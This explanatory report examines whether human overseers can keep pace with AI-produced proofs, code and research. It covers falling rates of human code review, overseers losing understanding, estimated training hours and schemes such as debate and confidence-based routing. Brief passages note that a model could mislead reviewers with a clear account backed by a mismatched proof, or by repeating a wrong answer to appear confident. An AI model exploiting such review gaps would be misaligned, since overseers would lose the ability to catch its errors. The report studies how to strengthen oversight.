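In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved a result in fluid dynamics, with AI contributing a significant part of the argument. They showed that the equations for some idealised fluids can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow breaks down after a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on it. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the two had worked extensively for several weeks to put the argument into an acceptable form. That work allowed Buckmaster to explain some of the key ideas to Tao by phone.

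How quickly experts understand a result seems to depend heavily on how much of it they expected. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them. The first was a blow-up proof for a fluid without friction or any outside force, which was already readable. The second was a similar proof for fluids with friction. It still needed proper writing up, but its strategy was clear because it followed a path experts had already thought might work. The last was the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Tao thought would take some time to digest, though it helped that there was a human author to ask.

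AI may speed up the search for mistakes more than it does understanding. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that another expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Someone still has to confirm those problems.

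A readable explanation can also create false confidence. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof of a blow-up result for fluids with friction. The paper shows that the two versions do not correspond, so the computer had checked a different argument from the one people were reading. An overseer could be misled in the same way if an AI gave her a clear account of its work and a certificate that covered something else.

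Nobody has measured how much faster mathematicians understand a proof with AI than without it. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed an experiment in using AI to improve people's understanding of mathematics rather than replace it. The experiment builds on recent work that ruled out Siegel zeros, which are exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions in number theory. It invited people to explore the arguments and had no comparison group.

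### Why an overseer cannot copy the experts

Experts absorbed several new results in days, but they had already spent decades learning everything else, so these cases are weak evidence that people can keep up with AI. A grandmaster needs to add only one new idea to a very large store of patterns. Someone who has just learned the rules would need most of that store before she could understand the idea. Likewise, Rubinstein's 265 pages save time for a number theorist, but a security engineer would first have to learn number theory.

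The quick cases are also not typical, because experts first explain the results closest to their own work and don't give seminars on results that nobody can explain. An overseer, however, has to judge whatever the AI produces, which may combine several fields. Even Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics in his own proof.

The mathematical community could trust the Riemann proof within a day, without first understanding it, because everyone already agreed on exactly what the proof had to show and had a short formal statement of it. Machine checking can also let people trust other work that they can specify this precisely. But no one has a formal statement of what it means for an AI system to behave well when the stakes are real, so the Riemann case doesn't show that people can judge an AI system's behavior without understanding it.

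Even when a formal statement is possible, someone has to confirm that it expresses what was intended. Experts had done this for the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude found a proof. For new software, an overseer might have to check the statement herself, and perhaps the same AI wrote it. For the program that should open only files in /safedir, a proof about file paths could be correct and still miss symbolic links. A computer can check a proof with millions of lines, but an overseer who is new to the field may not notice what a one-line statement leaves out.

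## How well reviewers keep up with AI-written code and research

Programmers at AI companies were among the first people whose main job became judging an AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read all of those lines.

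Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August and at least collaborated on more than 90%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked.

Some staff at AI companies say they have lost track of the work. One Anthropic employee wrote about days when everything breaks: "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote about hardly looking at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said people there now have to ask one AI to read another's output, although they were still reading the code themselves a model generation or so earlier. Remarks from three people don't show how common the experience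 is.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the figures the two companies publish measures what staff understand. The closest measure is how often people step in to correct an agent. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. But someone can step in after a program crashes without understanding why it crashed.

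Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude less often than they used to. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. A second copy of Claude judges success, partly by whether the person had to correct anything. The rate would rise if Claude's work improved, but it might also rise if people noticed fewer of its mistakes.

### A company that doubled its output

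The most detailed record comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them.

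| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of changes at the company rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

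A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or the AI reviewer may already have raised her point. These trends also come from one company, with nothing to compare them to, and late in the period the company deliberately began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI's code than with people's. One study compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others, and they received about 9% more human comments. Review therefore seems to have declined for all code.

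### What steady revert rates can detect

Less human review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. Both measures should have been worse if reviewers had let through a lot of code that broke things immediately.

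Both measures would miss slower damage. Before a change is reverted, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than patch it. A change with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success on both measures. The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, but the researchers can't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

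Human review also missed a lot before AI wrote most of the code. Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This doesn't show that AI can replace human reviewers, because the test left out bugs that people caught before they caused an incident, and the AI might have missed some of those.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a more informative measure. When someone finds a defect, the company would check how much human and automated review the work had received. Comparing many such cases could show which kinds of review miss serious defects, but it would leave out defects that nobody ever finds.

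### Comments per line in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues checked whether human review of public code had thinned in the same way. They collected pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI and compared those from the first quarter of 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026. For changes that a person had reviewed, they counted the comments other people left on particular lines.

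In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for the rest. The median regular contributor was by then submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying these figures suggests that a contributor's code received about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as many lines. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different groups of people, but it fits He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer at the company they studied commented on about as many changes as before.

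Reviewers of open-source code did not skip many more changes than before. People kept reviewing around 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use. The share was about eight points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. The exception was 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but fewer than 30% by the end of the study period.

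Comments per line is an imperfect measure of attention. The line counts include files that software generates automatically, which nobody would normally read. If AI produces wordier code, there are fewer comments per line even when reviewers are just as careful. The researchers could identify AI use only where a tool had left a trace, which was in 17% of changes by the end. Many changes they counted as human work probably had AI help too, which may be why comments on both kinds fell.

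### More to read, or harder to read?

Overseers can fall behind because there is too much to review or because the work is too hard to understand. For ordinary code, the evidence suggests that the main problem is volume. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025 but is now about as good. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

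There are also some signs that AI-written changes are harder to review. In the comparison by He and colleagues, they took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval or rejection. They needed no more rounds of revision, so reviewers may have found them harder to follow, or the changes may have waited longer in crowded queues. Difficulty is a much bigger obstacle in research mathematics, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed.

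In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand code changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Interviews for the study suggest that the growing number of changes may be one reason they use AI.

Faster understanding would help reviewers, but their load is growing quickly. At He and colleagues' company, each reviewer had twice as many changes to review and the median change was 1.7 times as long, which meant roughly 3.5 times as many lines to cover. In most of the tutoring trials, AI help sped up learning by a much smaller factor.

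### Why better AI may not remove the bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses a simple model to argue that people's share of the work will keep growing with the size of the task. The model treats a task as E separate decisions. A fixed share of them, ν, are new, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. She has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide the work into pieces. Her total effort is

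H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the average costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. A better AI makes the number in brackets smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort.

Suppose a task involves 1,000 decisions, 30% of them new, and specifying each new decision takes one unit of effort. With the weaker AI in Liang's simulation, the person spends about 840 units: 300 on specifying, 50 on checking and 490 on correcting mistakes. A much more capable AI reduces the total to about 360 units, but specifying still takes 300.

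Liang says openly that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions already contain it. The model is therefore only as good as its assumptions, and several of them could fail:

- One instruction may settle many decisions. "Never delete customer records" could answer hundreds of later questions.
- A machine may be able to check the output, as it did for the Riemann proof. This removes most of the checking but not the need to specify what the output should do.
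- The person may not care how the AI reaches a goal. If she can state the goal in a sentence and measure success, her effort need not grow with the task.
- The AI may learn what she wants as it works. If the chance that decision number t is new falls as 1/t, a task of 1,000 decisions contains about 7.5 new ones and a task of 2,000 only about 8.2.

Liang considers the last of these the most likely way for the model to fail, but says no current system learns like this during a task. Much of Liang's evidence comes from tools of early to mid 2025, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for today's agents.

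Reviewers can also check a random sample of changes without relying on the model. If 10% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who examines 22 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty change, whether the company produced a thousand that month or a million. She can therefore learn that something is going wrong without her work growing in proportion to the output, but she won't find a dangerous change that falls outside the sample.

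In the model, good supervision also takes effort, which people may not put in. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes tripled, but the typical reviewer commented on no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets.

### What people stop learning when they stop writing code

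Liang's model leaves out changes in what the reviewer knows. Programmers learn much of what they know about a program by working on it. A programmer who writes code to rank test results has to decide how to handle a missing result. If an agent writes the code, the programmer may never learn that there was a decision to make.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. A team's software ranks the AI models the team has trained and passes the best one to other teams. People have reviewed every change to this software. The team's leader can explain why it combines three scores into one, but wrongly says that it leaves out any training run that stopped early. It actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could come first.

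Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time but give developers less reason to read the code. When there is too much code to review carefully, later changes can also become harder to judge, because a reviewer who skimmed the earlier ones understands less of the program.

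People may also learn less from one another. OpenAI says that researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, which it probably does for the people with questions. But the colleagues who used to answer them have lost one way of learning what was going wrong in other people's work.

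The experimental evidence on lost understanding is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who used AI to work with a new library knew less about it afterwards than those who didn't. An experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found no sign that code written with AI help was harder for other developers to take over and maintain. That is encouraging for engineers who inherit such code, but it doesn't show how much the original developers understood.

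Programmers have given up hands-on work before without losing control of the result. Few now write assembly, the detailed instructions that a processor follows, and Chan and colleagues note that higher-level languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. They add that AI could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and that agents leave more detailed records of their work than people do. But the comparison with assembly is imperfect, because a compiler, the program that translates a higher-level language into processor instructions, follows fixed rules and rarely makes mistakes. An agent also has to interpret what the programmer meant, so its code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

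People can regain lost understanding, but it takes time. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving people who take over an important system about two months to learn it after the person who knew it leaves, though this figure is based on their judgement rather than a measurement. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer now produces almost 90 changes in two months.

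## An estimate of how fast an overseer can be brought up to speed

Nobody has timed people as they learn to oversee AI in a field that is new to them, so this estimate is the reference's own, based on measurements that researchers made for other purposes. It covers only fields in which somebody already knows the right answers, because an overseer can then practise and find out when she is wrong.

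### How many hours of practice

The time an overseer needs depends on how much there is to learn and how long each part takes:

hours = (components × attempts per component × minutes per attempt) / (60 × speed multiplier)

If a field has 500 components and each takes seven attempts of six minutes, an overseer needs 21,000 minutes, or 350 hours, at a speed multiplier of 1 (no gain from AI help). That is ten weeks at 35 hours a week.

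The makers of the Digital Tutor, the Navy's 16-week computer course, counted 500 core ideas in their subject. The students Koedinger and colleagues studied needed about seven attempts to go from 65% to 80% correct. Six minutes is a guess at how long an overseer takes to read a short piece of work, judge it and study the correction. For comparison, Wen and colleagues gave their judges three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program.

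The Digital Tutor also provides a rough check. Sixteen weeks at 35 hours is 560 hours, or 9.6 minutes for each of seven attempts at 500 ideas. Counting only time at the computer gives 8.2 minutes, and including the daily group study gives 11. So the sailors took about 60% longer than the ten weeks in the example, even with one of the most effective courses on record.

This check covers only the time per idea, since the 500 comes from the same course. The sailors spent about 67 minutes on each idea, compared with 42 in the example. A core idea is larger than one of Koedinger's components, which may be a single step in a problem. If each idea contained five such components, the sailors spent about two minutes per attempt. Smaller components take less time each, so the total needn't change much with how finely someone divides the material, as long as the minutes assumed for each component match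 its size.

### Turning an effect size into a speed

Trials of AI tutors usually report effect sizes, which can't go straight into the formula. To know how much faster one group learned, we also need to know how far the other group came in the same time:

multiplier = (control group's gain + effect) / control group's gain

For the students in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, this gives (1.02 + 0.28) / 1.02, or about 1.27, which would cut 350 hours to about 275. The same 0.28 SD effect would have meant that AI doubled the speed of learning if the students without AI had gained 0.28 SD, or raised it by 10% if they had gained 2.8 SD.

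The standard deviation cancels out of this calculation, so the multiplier doesn't depend on how varied the students were. Using percentage points gives nearly the same multiplier, 1.28. But the conversion works only if both groups study for the same time and the before and after tests are equally hard. It also assumes that students learn at a steady rate, so it is less reliable for long courses.

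Other results from the same experiment imply a multiplier between 1.15 and 1.4. The low end comes from the effect after excluding students who admitted breaking the rules (0.15 SD), and the high end from the estimated effect on students who actually used the AI (0.41 SD).

For Khanmigo, the AI tutor tested in Tennessee, the control group's gain has to be taken from another study. *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (Hill, Bloom and colleagues, 2007) puts a normal year's progress in mathematics at about 0.3 SD for American pupils of middle school age. Oreopoulos and Low found that the programme added 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, so the multiplier is about (0.30 + 0.07) / 0.30, or 1.23. For a pupil who took part actively all year, the implied added gain is 0.14 SD, which raises the multiplier to nearly 1.5.

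However, a year's progress comes from all of a pupil's mathematics lessons, and pupils used Khanmigo only in remedial sessions. If those sessions normally produced a quarter of the year's progress, or 0.075 SD, the programme nearly doubled what pupils learned in them. The gain probably came from Khan Academy's exercises rather than the AI.

Fletcher and Morrison report effects of 3 to 8 SD for the Digital Tutor, but not how much the comparison groups had gained, so the formula can't convert them. Comparing course lengths works better. Students who had spent four weeks with the tutor outscored graduates of a self-paced course that took ten weeks on average. After seven weeks they outscored graduates of a 19-week class, and after 16 weeks graduates of a 35-week class. The other courses therefore took 2.5, 2.7 and 2.2 times as long.

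These multipliers would be minimums, since the tutor's students learned more as well as faster, but the knowledge tests may have favored the tutor. The ten-week course was also a weak baseline, which is why the evaluators excused its graduates from the later practical tests.

### Why "years" of progress mislead

Companies and researchers often translate an effect size into years of schooling. The result is not a reliable measure of speed, because it depends mostly on which grade's annual gain they use. *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions* shows that children's annual gains on American tests are large in the first years of school and then shrink. In mathematics they fall from about 1 SD in the early grades to about 0.3 in middle school and less than 0.15 near the end of high school.

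Khanmigo's 0.07 SD would therefore equal between two and three weeks of a 36-week school year for a seven-year-old, eight weeks for a twelve-year-old and about half a year for a sixteen-year-old. The equivalent time rises with age only because older pupils gain less on these tests in a normal year. Overseers don't follow a school curriculum, so none of these conversions applies to them.

Using years of work experience to estimate the multiplier causes the same confusion. The fleet technicians had 9.6 years of experience but did no better overall than people who had just finished the 35-week class. Comparing those 9.6 years with the Digital Tutor's 16 weeks therefore gives a misleading multiplier of about 31.

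An earlier trial of the tutor shows how much the estimate depends on the measure used. After seven weeks of the course, three experienced technicians interviewed seven of its students, along with graduates of the 19-week class, without knowing who had taken which course. They gave 2 points for a topic if someone seemed to have three months' experience and 3 points for one to three years. The tutor's students averaged 2.3 points, while the graduates averaged about 1, which meant less than three months. By this measure, seven weeks of study was worth some months on the job rather than several years.

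### Four cases

The table applies the multipliers to the 350 hours from the formula and to the 35 weeks that the Navy's ordinary course in a subject of this size actually took.

| How the overseer learns | Speed multiplier | Starting from 350 hours | Starting from a 35-week class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an AI do the work | about 0.8 | 440 hours (12 to 13 weeks) | 44 weeks |
| Studies with a general chatbot | 1.2 to 1.3 | 270 to 290 hours (about 8 weeks) | 27 to 29 weeks |
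| Takes a full-time course built for the field | 2.2 or more | 160 hours or less (under 5 weeks) | 16 weeks or less |
| Practises rare cases, as with Sherlock | several hundred | not comparable | not comparable |

The multiplier for delegation comes from the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment who had ChatGPT do all the work. A week later, they scored 0.24 SD lower than students without AI, who had kept a gain of about 1.04 SD. That gives a multiplier of (1.04 − 0.24) / 1.04, or 0.77. This figure is very uncertain because there were only seven such students. It could also be too high for overseers, since Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI scored 0.74 SD lower than those who didn't. If the developers without AI gained about 1 SD, the multiplier was below 0.3.

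The evidence for the chatbot row is better, but it comes from a single 35-minute session. Nobody has shown that people would keep learning 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast for several months.

The hours in the third column are probably too low. Koedinger's students already had software that corrected them immediately and offered hints, so applying a multiplier to their seven attempts may count some of that help twice. The problem is most obvious for the purpose-built course, for which the formula gives less than five weeks. The Digital Tutor took 16 weeks to teach the 500 ideas on which the estimate is based. Sixteen weeks is the best-supported figure in the table because people have done it, but it requires a course like the Digital Tutor, which took more than three years to develop. With only a chatbot, half a year is a more cautious plan than eight weeks.

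Sherlock's multiplier comes from comparing its 20 to 25 hours of training on rare faults with four years of work, or about 8,000 hours. But a technician might meet only 20 such faults in those four years and spend an hour on each. If Sherlock presented the same 20 faults in 20 hours, she would learn no more from each one than at work. The program would have removed nearly four years of waiting for faults to occur, without helping her learn any more per hour of practice.

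Collected examples can also save overseers time. A reviewer might see agents make a particular dangerous mistake only twice a year on the job, but a trainer who has collected 30 examples can show them to her in a week. This speeds up only learning about rare cases, and someone has to find the examples first.

### Forgetting, prior knowledge and the last 20%

An overseer who practises for the 350 hours is 80% accurate on the day she finishes. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students without AI lost roughly a quarter of their gain in the week after they studied.

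Two more attempts at each component would help an overseer remember the material and raise the total from 350 hours to 450. The spacing experiments by Cepeda and colleagues suggest that at least one of these attempts should come several weeks later, so even a very fast tutor couldn't fit the whole programme into two weeks.

Prior knowledge can change the total much more. Students who started at the 75th percentile needed about four attempts per component, and those at the 25th needed about 13. At those rates, learning all 500 components would take 200 hours for the first group and 650 for the second. An overseer who has already mastered 400 of the components needs only 70 hours to learn the other 100.

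These savings come from having less to learn, not from learning faster. In the chemistry records behind *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, students who were better prepared in mathematics started out knowing more but learned at almost the same rate. Choosing people with good grades helps less than choosing people who know the subject. Among Contractor and Reyes's students without AI, a grade average one SD higher predicted a test score about 0.22 SD higher, slightly less than the gain from access to AI.

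The largest adjustment is for accuracy. An overseer's judgement often depends on several components. If she gets each of five components right 80% of the time, her mistakes are independent, and any mistake makes the judgement wrong, she will judge correctly only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If she gets each right 95% of the time, she will judge correctly 77% of the time.

If each component took 26 attempts, the optimistic figure for reaching 95%, the total would be 1,300 hours, or 37 weeks. Real progress may well be slower. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, Chinese pupils practising individual musical pitches started at 65.6% correct, almost exactly where Koedinger's typical student did. They reached 70.4% on the fifth attempt but only 72.7% on the thirtieth. At Koedinger's rate of improvement, they would have reached about 96% by then.

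The music results are averages over pupils, and fewer pupils contributed to the later attempts. Recognising or producing pitches may also be harder to improve than reviewing code. Even so, the results show that a learner who reaches 80% on schedule may not reach 95% on schedule.

The Digital Tutor's results show a similar gap. Sixteen weeks of training produced good working technicians, which is enough for some oversight, but not people who could reliably check the work of the senior specialists who interviewed them.

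### Can she keep up with AI?

The AI systems an overseer will judge improve while she studies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this improvement using software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that it has also timed people on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time experts need for tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing.

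According to METR's growth rates, given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the longest time horizon of any model doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). At the faster rate, the horizon grows by about 45% during ten weeks of study and by about 80% during 16 weeks. An overseer who studies five hours a week needs 70 weeks to complete the same 350 hours, and by then the horizon is 13 times as long.

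Suppose an overseer studies full time, masters 50 components a week and forgets nothing. She starts with 500 components to learn, and the total she needs to know grows as fast as the time horizon.

| Weeks of study | Components she knows | Components she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 724 |
| 27 | 1,350 | 1,359 |
| 52 | 2,600 | 3,431 |

She comes very close to knowing enough after about half a year, then falls further and further behind. She learns a fixed amount each week, but the amount she needs to know grows by a fixed percentage, so it eventually grows by more each week than she can learn.

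The general condition is simple. If she learns r components a week, starts with N to learn and the total doubles every T weeks, she catches up only if, at some time t,

r × t ≥ N × 2^(t/T)

Her best chance comes at t = T / ln 2, which is 27 weeks here. For her to succeed then, N / r, the time she would need if the field stopped advancing, must be no more than T / (e × ln 2), or about 0.53 T. With a doubling time of 131 days, the limit is about 69.5 days, so ten weeks is slightly too long and the Navy's 16 weeks is far too long. With the slower doubling time of 196 days, the limit is about 15 weeks.

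A better tutor delays the point at which the overseer falls behind but doesn't prevent it. If she learned 100 components a week, she would catch up after a little over six weeks and fall behind again after about 72. To stay level permanently, she would have to keep increasing her learning speed.

But we have little reason to think the knowledge she needs doubles when the length of the task does. A program that takes an expert four hours to write may use the same language and libraries as one that takes two. METR tries to avoid tasks that can be split into independent pieces, such as repeating a short exercise a thousand times, so its longer tasks probably involve more parts that affect one another. She could therefore have more to keep track of without needing to know much more beforehand.

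If each doubling instead added 100 components, she would need 70 hours of study every 131 days, or less than four hours a week, which most overseers could manage. Whether the knowledge needed grows by a percentage or by a fixed amount therefore matters more than the exact doubling time, and nobody has measured which it does. The knowledge needed could also jump when a system starts working in a field its overseers don't know, regardless of how long the tasks are.

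The time horizon has other limits as a measure of what overseers face. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, but people are most needed to judge work that a computer can't score. In its January 2026 release, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that progress in the abilities relevant to AI research is getting harder to measure.

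The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But if METR's human experts were stronger on the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, and the data needed to test this were not available.

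Progress on real work may be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. Whether an overseer can catch up depends on that growth rate, and four months is a short period from which to estimate it. If her field's doubling time were a year, she could take up to 27 weeks to learn the existing material and still catch up.

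### What matters most

Doubling any of the three numbers in the formula's numerator doubles the hours, so the input we know least about matters most. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values from the 350-hour example.

| Input | Plausible range | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 100 to 5,000 | 70 to 3,500 |
| Attempts per component | 4 to 26 | 200 to 1,300 |
| Minutes per attempt | 3 to 20 | 175 to 1,170 |
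| Speed multiplier | 3 down to 0.8 | 120 to 440 |

These ranges are judgements, but the factors' order of importance is unlikely to change. The number of components matters most, and the speed multiplier, which most research on AI tutors tries to measure, matters least. Halving what an overseer has to know saves as much time as doubling how fast she learns, and may be easier for an organisation.

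Nobody has counted the components of an oversight job. To count them, researchers could give experienced reviewers a large set of AI-written work with known flaws, list the knowledge behind each correct judgement, and test which list best predicts the mistakes of new reviewers. If 50 components accounted for most of the mistakes, the estimate would fall from 350 hours to 35. If the list kept growing with every new batch of work, the 350-hour estimate would be far too low.

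The number of attempts depends mainly on the accuracy required and on how hard the components are. Lee and colleagues note that in Koedinger's data the learning rates for the middle half of components span 0.132 log-odds per attempt, around a typical rate of 0.09. If that range is roughly centred on the typical rate, a component at the slow end takes about 32 attempts to go from 65% to 80%, and one at the fast end takes about five. So even if the average is seven attempts, a few hard components could take up most of an overseer's time. Those components would also be the best ones to hand over to a tool or a specialist.

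A much higher multiplier would also overturn the estimate. If a current model could teach people five times as fast as they learn alone, the 350 hours would fall to 70, or two weeks. Showing this would take a trial in which people study for several weeks and then judge unfamiliar work without AI at least a month later. If the group that studied without AI gained 1 SD, even a multiplier of 2 would put the AI group 1 SD ahead, and a trial with only about 34 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

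## Forms of oversight that fit slow human learning

An overseer new to a field probably needs about 350 hours of practice to judge work in that field with 80% accuracy, and AI help seems to shorten that only modestly. An organisation that can't wait that long can reduce what overseers have to understand, choose people who already know the field, or train newcomers before the work arrives. It can also test what overseers understand, slow the work down, or let other AIs do the judging.

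### Making each judgement cheaper

Some AI safety researchers argue that oversight is limited mostly by human time. People could understand almost any single action by today's agents if they spent long enough on it, but they can't spend that long on each of thousands of actions. On this view, AI help is worth having whenever it lets people make better judgements in the same amount of time. The most worrying early systems may be only somewhat smarter than people. Such a system could easily do harm that a reviewer with six minutes would miss, though it would be surprising if a company that spent its whole budget looking for the harm couldn't find it.

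Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week and a careful review takes an hour. If agents submit 300 changes that week, she can review 30 of them carefully or give each one six minutes. An AI critic that cuts a careful review to 12 minutes lets her cover 150. If a model can learn as much from 30 careful ratings as from 300 quick ones, she can instead spend the full hour on each of the 30. Delay is a separate problem, because an agent must wait for her answer before deleting a file.

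This argument assumes that the overseer would eventually reach the right judgement, and the time she needs includes learning the field. Preparing for 350 hours adds about four minutes to each judgement if she makes 5,000 in that field, but seven hours if she makes only 50. Reducing the time per judgement is therefore a realistic aim for steady work, such as reviewing one company's code, but less so for work that keeps moving between fields. More time may not help at all with questions on which experts still disagree after years of study.

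### When checking is easier than producing

The hope that overseers can make judgements with little effort rests largely on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true in some cases, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, or a bug that a reviewer can confirm by running the program on the input that triggers it.

Confirming that a program has no serious flaw is much harder than finding one, because a program that fails on one input is faulty even if it passes on a thousand others. The person approving it may have to understand it almost as well as its author does. Unlike the author, though, she only has to know whether the solution is good enough, not what the best one would be.

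Debate could help even a judge who knows little about the field, because if a capable opponent points out no flaw in an argument, she can take that as evidence that there is none. But this works only if the opponent would have found and reported a flaw. An opponent might also recognise that a long argument reaches a false conclusion but be unable to say which step fails, leaving the judge without a small question she can settle.

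Machine-checked proof helps only when somebody can state formally what the computer should prove. That is possible for "this program never opens a file outside /safedir" but not for "this summary is fair to both sides". An overseer may be able to divide the job, for instance by having a computer prove that an agent's code can't change customers' payment records and then judging for herself whether the code is useful. That saves time, but she still has to answer the questions that nobody knows how to formalise.

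### Choosing who judges what

Hiring someone who already knows most of the field is the quickest way to get an expert overseer, because they have far less left to learn than a beginner.

An organisation can also divide the knowledge among several people, so that none of them has to know everything the others know. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects its report on a single patient, a system designer watches for falling accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model.

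Experts' time is scarce, so it should go to the cases where they help most. Jain and colleagues did this by sending people only the sentences on which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. They credit the resulting gain in accuracy to two conditions. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for it. An organisation can measure both before it relies on this method.

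Confident mistakes are the main weakness. The study's figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences and was confident about roughly 125 of those, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts would show how common these mistakes are but catch few of them. The researchers measured confidence by how often the AI repeated its verdict, so a model that was hiding something could appear confident by giving the same wrong answer every time.

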